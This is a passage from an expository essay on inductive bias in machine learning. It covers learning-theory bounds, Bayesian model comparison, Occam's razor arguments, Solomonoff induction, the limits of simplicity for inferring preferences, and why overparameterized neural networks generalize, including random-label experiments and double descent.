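The program chooses a single conjunction, although two conjunctions fit slightly better and an unrestricted rule fits perfectly. With 20,000 examples and the same sample errors, the penalties for one and two conjunctions would fall to 0.026 and 0.035, and the program would choose two. The penalty for "any rule" would still be above 4, so its error bound would be uninformative, because an error cannot exceed 1. Many large neural networks also have too much capacity for such bounds to be informative, but they generalize well.

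Considering four classes instead of one raises the penalty for a single conjunction only slightly, from 0.080 to 0.082. But the list still contains a bias. If the list is infinite, the learner cannot share δ equally between the classes, because equal positive shares would add up to more than δ. It has to give most classes very small shares, which increases their penalties. And when there are infinitely many possible inputs, even an infinite list of classes with finite VC dimension cannot contain every yes-or-no rule.

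### Why the size of the class is not enough

The finite-class bound uses only the number of models in H, so every class of the same size gets the same guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the two classes of 361 functions from the 19-value example: the straight lines, which include f₁, and the cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, modulo 19, which include f₂. For either class, 89 independent examples are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, provided the true function is in the class. (Some examples will repeat, as there are only 19 inputs.)

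If the true function is f₁, however, every cubic in the class is wrong about at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because the difference between it and f₁ is a cubic, which can be zero for at most three inputs. The learner will discover that the class doesn't contain the true function after four different inputs, because no cubic in the class can fit all four. If the true function is f₂, the straight lines fail in the same way.

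We can make another class of 361 functions by choosing any function and adding each straight line to it in turn. This gives 19¹⁷ classes, more than five sextillion, and each of the 19¹⁹ functions belongs to exactly one of them. Learning theory gives us a good reason to use one of these classes instead of the class of all functions, but no reason to prefer the straight lines to the others.

A learner who chose this class of cubics in advance would have exactly the same guarantee as one who chose the lines, even if nobody would think of the cubics without first looking at the data. Someone who invented the class to fit the three observations would have no such guarantee, because the bound requires a class chosen in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes one class seem natural and the other contrived, but the theorem doesn't explain the difference.

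Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the capacity of the class, not on how simple its members are. The bound would still hold for a small class made up entirely of complicated models. They count this as a strength of the theory, because its advice to keep the class small does not assume that the world is simple. They are right about that advice, but a small class is useful only if it contains a good model, and to choose such a class we have to rely on what we already know or assume about the problem.

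Structural risk minimization does not remove this difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a broad enough list of classes prevents underfitting, but that the learner can then overfit unless the order of the list happens to suit the problem. A learner that reaches the class containing f₂ before the class of straight lines will do well in a world where f₂ is true.

### Comparing models with Bayes' rule

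A Bayesian can favour less flexible models without excluding the others. Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses, and we compare two models. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, its probability of landing heads is unknown and could equally well be anything from 0 to 1.

The fair-coin model gives 6 heads a probability of 210/1,024, or 0.205. For the second model, we average over all the possible values of the unknown bias, which gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11, or 0.091. The probability of 6 heads is therefore about 2.3 times as high under the fair-coin model. If we thought the two models equally probable beforehand, the odds are now 2.3 to 1 that the coin is fair.

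| Heads in 10 tosses | Probability if the coin is fair | Probability if the bias is unknown | Probability at the best-fitting bias | Odds, starting from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.246 | 2.7 to 1 for fair |
| 6 | 0.205 | 0.091 | 0.251 | 2.3 to 1 for fair |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.267 | 1.3 to 1 for fair |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.302 | 2.1 to 1 for unknown |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.387 | 9.3 to 1 for unknown |

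The flexible model can always fit at least as well as the fair coin. For 6 heads in 10 tosses, we can set the bias to 0.6, which makes the result slightly more probable than a fair coin does. But we chose that bias after seeing the result. The flexible model's probabilities for the 11 possible results must add up to one, so allowing for 0 heads and 10 heads leaves less probability for 6. The fair-coin model concentrates its probability near 5, so it gives results close to 5 a higher probability than the flexible model does, and gives 9 a much lower one.

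MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, describes this penalty as a factor that multiplies the model's best fit. For 6 heads the factor is 0.091/0.251, or about 0.36. The flexible model fits 1.2 times as well as the fair coin, but falls behind after multiplying by 0.36. For 9 heads it fits about 40 times as well, so it stays well ahead after multiplying by 0.23.

The penalty can be very large when a model has several parameters. MacKay considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number, which predicts 15 and 19 next. Another is that a cubic formula with fractions as coefficients turns each number into the next. One such formula fits all four numbers exactly and predicts −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay assumes that the whole numbers, including the numerators of the fractions, lie between −50 and 50 and that the denominators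 lie between 1 and 50. The odds in favour of addition are then about forty million to one, because so few of the possible cubics would have produced this sequence.

These results depend on the priors for the parameters. Suppose the flexible model allows only biases between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally probable. The odds favoring the fair coin after 6 heads then fall from 2.3:1 to 1.04:1, and the odds favoring the flexible model after 9 heads fall from 9.3:1 to 1.4:1. MacKay replies that inference is impossible without assumptions, and that their details matter less in larger problems.

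A more serious limitation is that the penalty depends only on how flexible a theory is, however strange the theory may be. Suppose someone proposes the cubic formula that fits MacKay's sequence, with its coefficients fixed from the start. This theory has only one free parameter, the first number in the sequence. It therefore gives the data a higher probability than the theory of addition does, and only a low prior can count against it. Bayesian comparison penalizes the whole family of cubics, but by itself it gives no reason to reject one member of that family, just as the finite-class bound gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂.

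### When different priors converge

Two people with different priors may disagree about the same data, but more data will often resolve this. Suppose one person thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than biased 70% towards heads. If 100 tosses produce 70 heads, that result is about 3,700 times as probable for the biased coin, so the odds become about 3.7 to 1 in favour of bias. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, the odds are about 14,000 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would have reached the same conclusion sooner, but both are now practically certain that the coin is biased.

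When rival hypotheses give different probabilities to each new observation, the false ones will typically, and very probably, end up with probabilities close to zero as evidence accumulates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. *Essays on Learning and Induction* states a related theorem about whole systems of belief. If two Bayesians share their evidence and their priors assign zero to the same events, both are certain that their opinions will merge.

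The condition about zeros matters because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin is fair and remains certain after any number of heads in a row. A restriction bias has the same effect, because leaving a model out of the hypothesis class amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

People who assign zero probability to different possibilities can even move further apart as they see the same data. Suppose two people both start at 50% on whether a coin came from a certain mint. The first is certain that the mint's coins land heads 70% of the time and all others 30%. The second is certain of the reverse. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the first thinks the coin is 97% likely to be from the mint, and the second thinks it is 3% likely. If most tosses continue to land heads, the gap will widen. Nielsen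 and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, confirm that rational people can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

Data also cannot bring people into agreement about a quantity that is not identifiable. Belot gives the example of trying to work out a fair coin's denomination from whether it lands heads or tails. Any given sequence of tosses has the same probability whatever the denomination, so a person who starts out 80% confident that the coin is a quarter stays 80% confident. The same is true of beliefs about the bathroom scale's fixed error.

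In other cases the rivals make different predictions, but only later, as the green and grue hypotheses do. If one person gives grue a probability of 1%, another gives it 50%, and both give the rest to green, they will still be as far apart at the end of 2049. The first emeralds examined after that will distinguish green from grue, but not from a rival with a later date. The convergence theorems describe what happens in the long run, without limiting how long that takes, but a learner has to make its next prediction now.

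It is also unclear how much the theorems should reassure us, because the certainty that opinions will converge comes from the Bayesian's own prior. Belot considers the problem of identifying properties of an endless sequence of zeros and ones when every sequence is possible. For some properties, any Bayesian will fail to reach the truth on most sequences, in a precise mathematical sense of "most". But Bayesians are certain they will succeed, because their priors assign a total probability of zero to the sequences on which they fail.

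## Why prefer the simpler model?

A learner who has to predict before the evidence has settled the question needs some way to choose among the models that fit. The usual advice is to choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Its defenders make three different claims: that simpler models are more likely to be true, that they predict better, or that preferring them is a good strategy whatever the truth is. (Simple models are also easier to use, but convenience is no reason to believe them.)

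A false model can predict better than a family of models that contains the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 52% of the time. The fair-coin model is false, but only by 2 percentage points. A more flexible model estimates the chance of heads as the share observed so far. After ten tosses, that estimate is typically off by about 16 points. The fair-coin model has a lower average squared error until we have seen about 624 tosses.

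### Is a simpler model more likely to be true?

The claim that simpler models are more likely to be true is an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's version, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can prove this, but argues that we need some basic principle to explain why induction works and that this one is a good candidate.

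Every straight line is also a cubic whose higher coefficients are zero, so "the curve is a line" can never be more probable than "the curve is a cubic". We have to compare lines with cubics that bend, and probability theory does not imply that either is more probable.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption that the world is simple hard to believe when it is stated so generally. They allow that the success of machine learning may be evidence for it, but they want to explain that success in the first place. They also suggest that some of the simplicity may come from how people collect and organize data, rather than from the world alone.

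### Akaike and Sober on prediction

In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to estimate how well a family of models will predict. We find the member of the family that fits best, take the natural logarithm of its likelihood, and subtract the number of adjustable parameters, k:

score = ln(highest likelihood) − k

The subtraction corrects for the fact that a fitted parameter partly follows the noise. Suppose we estimate an average from n measurements with normally distributed errors of known size. The expected log-likelihood of the fitted average is 1/2 higher than that of the true average on those measurements, and 1/2 lower on n new ones. The fit therefore exaggerates predictive success by 1 for each parameter.

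We can apply the score to ten tosses of a coin, although the correction is accurate only for larger samples. The fair-coin model has no adjustable parameters, and the model with an unknown bias has one.

| Heads in 10 tosses | Score if the coin is fair | Score if the bias is unknown | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.58 | −2.38 | fair |
| 7 | −2.14 | −2.32 | fair |
| 8 | −3.12 | −2.20 | unknown |
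| 9 | −4.63 | −1.95 | unknown |

The Bayesian comparison in the last section selected the same models, but Akaike's score needs no prior and does not measure how probable a model is. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used the score in 1994 to argue that simplicity matters because it helps us predict accurately, even when the simpler model is false.

Akaike's method is a good defence of simplicity when we fit curves to noisy data, but it does not extend to every scientific dispute. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, most philosophers now think that it does not explain, for example, why we should prefer Copernicus's astronomy to Ptolemy's. Forster and Sober also noticed what became known as the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, someone can propose a single complicated curve that fits perfectly. Its coefficients are already fixed, so it has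 no adjustable parameters and receives no penalty. The answer, as with the finite-class bound, is that the correction is valid only for families chosen before seeing the data.

### Kelly on changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends Occam's razor as a strategy for reaching the truth, without assuming that the truth is simple. Suppose a lamp will flash a finite number of times, at moments nobody can predict, and we have to say how many flashes there will be in total. The simplest answer is always the number we have seen so far. Someone who always gives the simplest answer changes it once per flash, and is right from the last flash onwards.

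Now suppose someone answers "one" before seeing any flashes. If the lamp stays dark, they must eventually switch to "none", or they would never reach the truth in the case where it never flashes. The lamp may then flash and force them back to "one". They would then have changed their mind twice, where the simple rule would have required one change.

In general, if there are n flashes, any strategy that is sure to reach the truth eventually can be forced by unlucky timing to change its answer at least n times. The simple rule never needs more than n changes, but the person who began with "one" may need n + 1. The flashes could stand for any effects that complicate a theory, such as new kinds of particle or further terms in an equation.

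The argument concerns only the worst case, so someone who guesses "one" may still be right from the start. It also gives no probability that the current answer is correct, since the lamp could flash again tomorrow. Norton calls this kind of argument pragmatic because it concerns economy of search. That seems fair, since needing fewer changes of mind is an advantage of a strategy but not evidence for its current answer.

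### Norton on local facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) denies that any universal principle of parsimony can guide us to the truth. Norton argues that when an appeal to simplicity succeeds, it is because the appeal stands in for facts about the particular case. Sober took a similar view in 1988, before working on Akaike's method.

According to Norton, choosing a curve to fit the data depends on knowing how the errors arise, which formulas suit the process we are studying, and which families of curves to try first because they correspond to stronger or more probable causes.

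The Moon and the Sun cause the tides, so oceanographers fit waves with known periods, such as 12.42 hours for the main lunar tide. Once we know the period, a wave around the average sea level needs only two numbers, its size and its timing. A polynomial would need more terms for every extra day of readings, and its predictions would head towards infinity soon after the last reading. For the height of a dropped stone, however, a polynomial in time works better. In both cases, we know which formula to treat as simple because we know something about the cause.

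*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of induction, not about facts of this kind. The coin that lands heads 52% of the time supports this objection. Whether to use the fair-coin model after ten tosses depends partly on whether we want a true model or good predictions, and facts about the coin can't settle which we want. We also learned the facts about the Moon and the tides by induction, as we did the chemistry of emeralds.

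### Simple classes and simple models

The guarantees of learning theory depend on the capacity of a model class, and they hold even if every model in a small class is complicated. In the 2026 part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg uses such guarantees to defend trading fit for simplicity, as structural risk minimization does.

Suppose that for each model in a class, we want to calculate in advance a number of examples that guarantees a learner will do almost as well as that model. Sterkenburg proves that if the class has infinite VC dimension, a learner that only minimizes its errors on the examples cannot provide this guarantee. Structural risk minimization can, if we can divide the class into a sequence of smaller classes that each have finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg concludes, without assuming that the truth is simple, that we should trade fit for simplicity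 if we want the guarantee.

Trading fit for simplicity may help only when the truth is simple. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared a learner that makes this trade with one that only minimizes its errors, using a low-capacity class of models and a high-capacity one. The learner that made the trade had the better bound when the true model was in the low-capacity class, but the other learner had the better bound when the true model was in the high-capacity class.

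Sterkenburg replies that the learner does not know which situation it is in. If the smaller classes can together approximate every rule, a learner that makes the trade will approach the lowest possible error as it gets more data, wherever the best model lies. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who says a strategy "cannot be true or false, it is 'clever' or 'stupid'".

This long-run guarantee is weak on its own. If we could list all possible inputs, a program that memorizes its examples and answers "no" to everything else would also meet it. Sterkenburg also acknowledges that nobody has proved that other methods, such as cross-validation, lack the stronger guarantees. Like the finite-class bound, the argument gives no general reason to prefer lines to quadratic curves. To rank individual models, we need a measure of how simple each one is.

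### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious measure is the length of a computer program. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction based on it in 1964, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. In its standard form, the method predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones:

1. Choose a programming language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one. Each program is a hypothesis about the sequence.
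2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. This is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the bits observed so far.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and, for simplicity, only three programs remain. Their lengths are invented.

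| Program | Length in bits | Next bit | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Print 010101, then 1 for ever | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Print 010101, then 10 over and over | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The next bit is 0 with probability 32/35, or about 0.91. If a program describes a random process, such as a biased coin, we multiply its weight by the probability it gives the data, as in Bayes' rule.

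The main result is a bound on the method's errors. Let the loss of a prediction be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next. Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x, and μ(x) for the probability given by one hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long. M(x) is a weighted sum in which 2^−ℓ μ(x) is one of the terms, so:

M(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ μ(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives:

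total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the hypothesis + ℓ

If a 100-bit program generates the sequence exactly, it has no loss, and the mixture's total loss never exceeds 100. The mixture loses at least 1 whenever it gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence. If the source is random but computable, the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, and the expected sum of their squared errors is at most about 0.35ℓ.

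### Why nobody can run it

No computer can carry out this method exactly. Some programs run for ever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

Hilary Putnam had already found a more general obstacle in 1963, which is that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a computable method eventually predicts every computable sequence well. We can construct a sequence by running the method at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. But the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

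Supporters therefore treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods should approximate, for example by running many programs for a limited time. Sterkenburg replies that a computable approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. Moreover, any practical method counts as a finite approximation of Solomonoff induction in some programming language, so we learn little about how well a method will predict by calling it an approximation.

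Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity explains the guarantee, because the proof needs only a positive weight for every hypothesis. If we replaced 2^−ℓ with some other positive weight w, the extra loss would be at most −log₂ w. A learner with infinitely many programs, like one with infinitely many classes, must give nearly all of them very small weights, but this does not determine which programs should get the large weights.

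### What a change of language can do

The shortest-program measure that Goldblum and colleagues used is called Kolmogorov complexity. Its value for a string x, written K_L(x), depends on the programming language L, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages L and L′, there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

|K_L(x) − K_L′(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in L that runs programs written in L′. We can put the interpreter in front of any program in L′ to get a program in L that does the same thing. This adds only the interpreter's length, which does not depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

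If c is 1,000 bits and the shortest description of the data is a billion bits long, the choice of language hardly affects the total length. But with little data, that choice can determine which hypothesis is favored, because a 1,000-bit difference in a program's length changes its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The functions f₁ and f₂ both fit the three observations in the 19-value example, but for the input 0, f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9. In some ordinary language, the program for f₁ might be 20 bits long and the program for f₂ 60 bits long. We can then define a new language in which the single bit 0 is the program for f₂, and every other program is a 1 followed by an ordinary program.

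| | Ordinary language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Length of f₁ | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Length of f₂ | 60 bits | 1 bit |
| Ratio of weights | about a trillion to 1 for f₁ | about a million to 1 for f₂ |

The same trick can make any chosen model short. The error bound holds in both languages, and if f₁ is true, it rises only from 20 to 21 in the new one. But this doesn't help a learner who has seen three values and must predict the fourth. The new language gives f₂ far more weight than f₁, so if f₁ is true, the prediction will probably be wrong.

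Ruling out the new language as contrived would require a standard for what counts as a natural one. Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, two versions of Solomonoff's prior can give probabilities that differ by any factor. For two languages fixed in advance, the average complexities per bit do converge, but only as the sequence grows.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language, and that almost any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. In 2026 they proposed replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility. A piece of information is accessible if we can retrieve or compute it from what we already have using a short instruction.

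How much information someone needs to obtain the text of *Hamlet* depends on their other resources. Someone with none needs the whole text, but a person with the right software needs only a compressed file. With an internet connection, a short command that downloads the play is enough. Next year's sports results are inaccessible to everyone, because no short instruction can retrieve them today.

Formally, Ebtekar and colleagues give Solomonoff's machine an additional string, q, containing all the information available to the learner. They call the machine together with q an "information vantage point". Weights now depend on the length of programs that can read q. If we already use several programming languages, q contains their interpreters, and a program can invoke any of them with a short instruction, so the language we started with matters less.

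They also prove a more informative error bound. A rival predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in q, plus a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. Suppose two rivals each need a million bits of code. One's code is mostly random numbers unrelated to the data, and the other's is mostly next year's sports results. The length-based bound would allow either rival an advantage of a million bits. Under the new bound, the random numbers are almost no help, while the sports results may help a great deal, but nobody can obtain them.

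The proposal also distinguishes f₁ from f₂. We could easily write a program that chooses f₁ given only that the input 4 returns 4. But for a program to choose f₂ without all three observations, we would have to build equivalent information into it.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction*, which Ebtekar and colleagues cite as a challenge to the older theory, argues that no universal method can escape restrictive assumptions. The lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems still holds for every computable method. Sterkenburg thinks that advising people to approximate the universal ideal is little more than advising them to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Any further argument for one approximation over another is an argument for a particular inductive bias, and it would be more useful to ask which situations that bias suits.

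Both sides hold that prediction requires an inductive bias from outside the data. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative would do much better, not that the accessible hypothesis is true. This claim resembles Schurz's defence of meta-induction. They also have a better answer than Solomonoff's original theory to the question of which language to use. But their guarantee still applies to a method that nobody can run, and they acknowledge that any computable predictor can do arbitrarily worse than some rival that takes about the same time to compute. Sterkenburg's objection therefore still applies to every predictor that people can use.

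### When simplicity cannot identify a goal

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the simplest explanation might not be the right one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this for inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Researchers hope AI systems can use this method to learn what people want.

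Suppose a woman buys coffee every morning and never buys tea. We can explain this by combining a goal with a planner, a rule that turns goals into actions.

| Planner | Goal | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses whatever serves the goal best | To have coffee | Buys coffee |
| Chooses whatever serves the goal worst | To avoid coffee | Buys coffee |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever the goal | None | Buys coffee |

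The same construction works for any behaviour. Let π be a complete description of what a person would do in every situation. Define a goal R that gives 1 point for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. A planner that maximizes points under R produces π, as does one that minimizes points under −R and one that follows π and ignores goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π, so further observation cannot help distinguish these planners.

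They then ask whether a preference for short programs would help, and argue that it would not:

1. Any planner and goal that explain the behaviour also generate it, since we only have to apply the planner to the goal. The shortest description of the pair can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the shortest description of π.
2. A few more instructions turn a description of π into any of the three explanations above. Each of them is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation.
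3. Whatever the person's real planner and goal may be, reversing both takes only a few instructions and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The real goal and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

The argument assumes a language in which operations such as "reverse the goal" are short. As with f₂, we could define a language that encodes the real planner and goal in a single bit, but only if we already knew what they were.

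Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the real explanation is considerably more complex than these artificial ones, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes, including how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay for chocolate or wine. This part of the argument is less secure, because if human behaviour does come from goals and biases, the shortest description of the behaviour may already include them. The real explanation would then be about as short as the artificial ones. But it would still be only as simple as its own reversal, so simplicity could not identify the goal.

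The mistake could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever a machine does on someone's behalf, there is a goal compatible with that person's behaviour for which the machine falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

People do infer one another's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot get these assumptions from observation and simplicity alone. Asking the woman what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. She may say "coffee" because she wants it and is honest, or because she wants to avoid it and always acts against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts with a nearly rational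 planner and then adjusts it to fit people's systematic mistakes. This starting point is much closer to the explanation that she wants coffee than to the explanation that she wants to avoid it, but watching her buy coffee, however many times, could not justify it.

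## Which of the models that fit does a neural network learn?

Structural risk minimization requires its user to write down a list of classes, and Solomonoff induction requires its user to choose a language. Neural networks also have an inductive bias, but much of it arises without anyone choosing it.

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to each total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training usually starts from random weights. The program takes a few examples at a time, measures the errors in the network's outputs, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces them. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. Each example places a condition on the weights, so a network with more weights than examples is like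 a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Usually, infinitely many choices of weights fit the examples, and these can give different outputs for new cases.

### The random-label experiment

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on these images, then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again.

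| Network | Weights | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

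Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the networks learned nothing general from the random labels, although they fitted them almost perfectly. Training took only a small factor longer than with real labels. The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When trained on real labels, it classified 59.8% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

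When the team randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, each described by d numbers. The network first combines the d numbers into one, so that the examples lie along a line. It then bends its output just before each example by the amount needed to fit that example's label, which leaves its outputs for earlier examples unchanged. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights. The networks in the table had at least ten times as many.

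### Why capacity does not explain the result

With random labels, the small Inception network had no training error and a test error of 90%. Any valid capacity bound on the gap between training and test error must therefore be at least about 90 percentage points for this class of networks. The bound does not depend on the labels, so it is just as large for real labels, although the gap there was only 14 points.

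Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment rules out the possibility that gradient descent can reach only a small, low-capacity part of the class. If that were so, training would have failed to fit the random labels.

Deliberate restraints do not explain the result either. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights and train on randomly cropped copies of the images. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test images with both and 85.75% with neither. The architecture made a much larger difference. All four networks fitted the real labels perfectly, but their test accuracy ranged from 51% to 86%. The best two use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so part of their bias comes from an assumption their designers built in.

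### The solution with the smallest weights

We can work out exactly which solution gradient descent finds when the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example.

If both weights start at zero and each step adds a quarter of the remaining error to each, they go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.75), then (0.875, 0.875), and approach (1, 1). They stay equal because the two inputs are equal.

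| Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Norm | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 5.83 | 5 |

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and (1, 1) has the smallest norm of all the solutions. The same is true for any number of weights and examples, if gradient descent starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit:

1. When the error on an example with inputs x is e, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of e times x from the weights. The final weights, w, are therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs.
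2. Let w + v be any other solution. It gives the same outputs as w on the training examples, so v · x = 0 for each of their inputs x. Since w is a sum of multiples of these inputs, v · w = 0 as well.
3. It follows that ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is greater than ‖w‖².

Nothing in the program refers to the norm, so this is a preference bias that comes entirely from the search. It also depends on the starting point. If the weights start at (3, 1), both fall by 1 and end at (2, 0). The proof does not extend to deep networks, but their starting points can also matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports experiments in which networks could fit the training set and still depend on their initial weights.

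Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm solution for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It fitted every training label and had a test error of only 1.2%. When they first filtered the images to pick out edges and textures, the error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Choosing the smallest norm can therefore give a good model once we have decided how to describe the images, but it does not show which description is better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the norm is only a small part of the explanation.

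### Double descent

According to textbooks, test error first falls as a model class grows, then rises as the learner starts to overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that test error often falls again if the class keeps growing after it can fit the training data perfectly, a pattern they named double descent.

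To see how additional weights can help, suppose the correct output is the sum of two inputs. The first training example has inputs (1, 1) and a recorded output of 2. The second has inputs (1, 1.1), but its output is wrongly recorded as 2.3 instead of 2.1. A new case has inputs (1, 0.5), so its correct output is 1.5.

| Inputs used | Weights learned | Perfect fit? | Prediction for the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
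| The first | 2.15 | no | 2.15 |
| Both | −1, 3 | yes | 0.5 |
| Both, plus a marker for each training example | 0.82, 0.87, 0.30, 0.52 | yes | 1.26 |

With two weights and two examples, only one solution exists, and the small recording error pushes it far from the correct weights of 1 and 1. A marker is an additional input that is 1 for one training example and 0 for everything else. Adding the two markers gives four weights and infinitely many solutions. In the solution with the smallest norm, the markers' weights fit part of the recording error. The markers are 0 for the new case, so they do not affect its prediction.

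The last row is an example of benign interpolation, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin. In the cases they studied, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and has little effect elsewhere.

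Belkin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 MNIST digits, using random features of the images as inputs and choosing the smallest-norm solution when several fit equally well. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, just enough for a perfect fit, and the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more features the error fell, eventually below its lowest point before the peak. The norm of the solution also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell.

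A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits, produced a similar curve. The peak came at about 40,000 weights, which is the number of training images times the ten possible digits. A network of this kind has that many weights when it has about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed double descent in these experiments, and physicists had described it in simpler models by 1989.

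Double descent means that a learner can predict better when the data underdetermine its weights more. A larger class gives the learner more models that fit the data to choose from, which helps only if its preference among them favors models that predict well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that researchers believe such a preference causes double descent in deep networks, but that it is hard to identify which measure of complexity training keeps small.

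### Random weights usually produce simple functions

Many different settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions arise from far more settings than others. Gradient descent may therefore not be the main source of the bias.

A single unit with two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b at random from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the unit answers "yes" to every input in about 28% of draws and "no" to every input in another 28%. None of the other 14 functions has a probability above 5%. Two of them, "exactly one input is yes" and its opposite, never occur, although a network with another layer could produce them.

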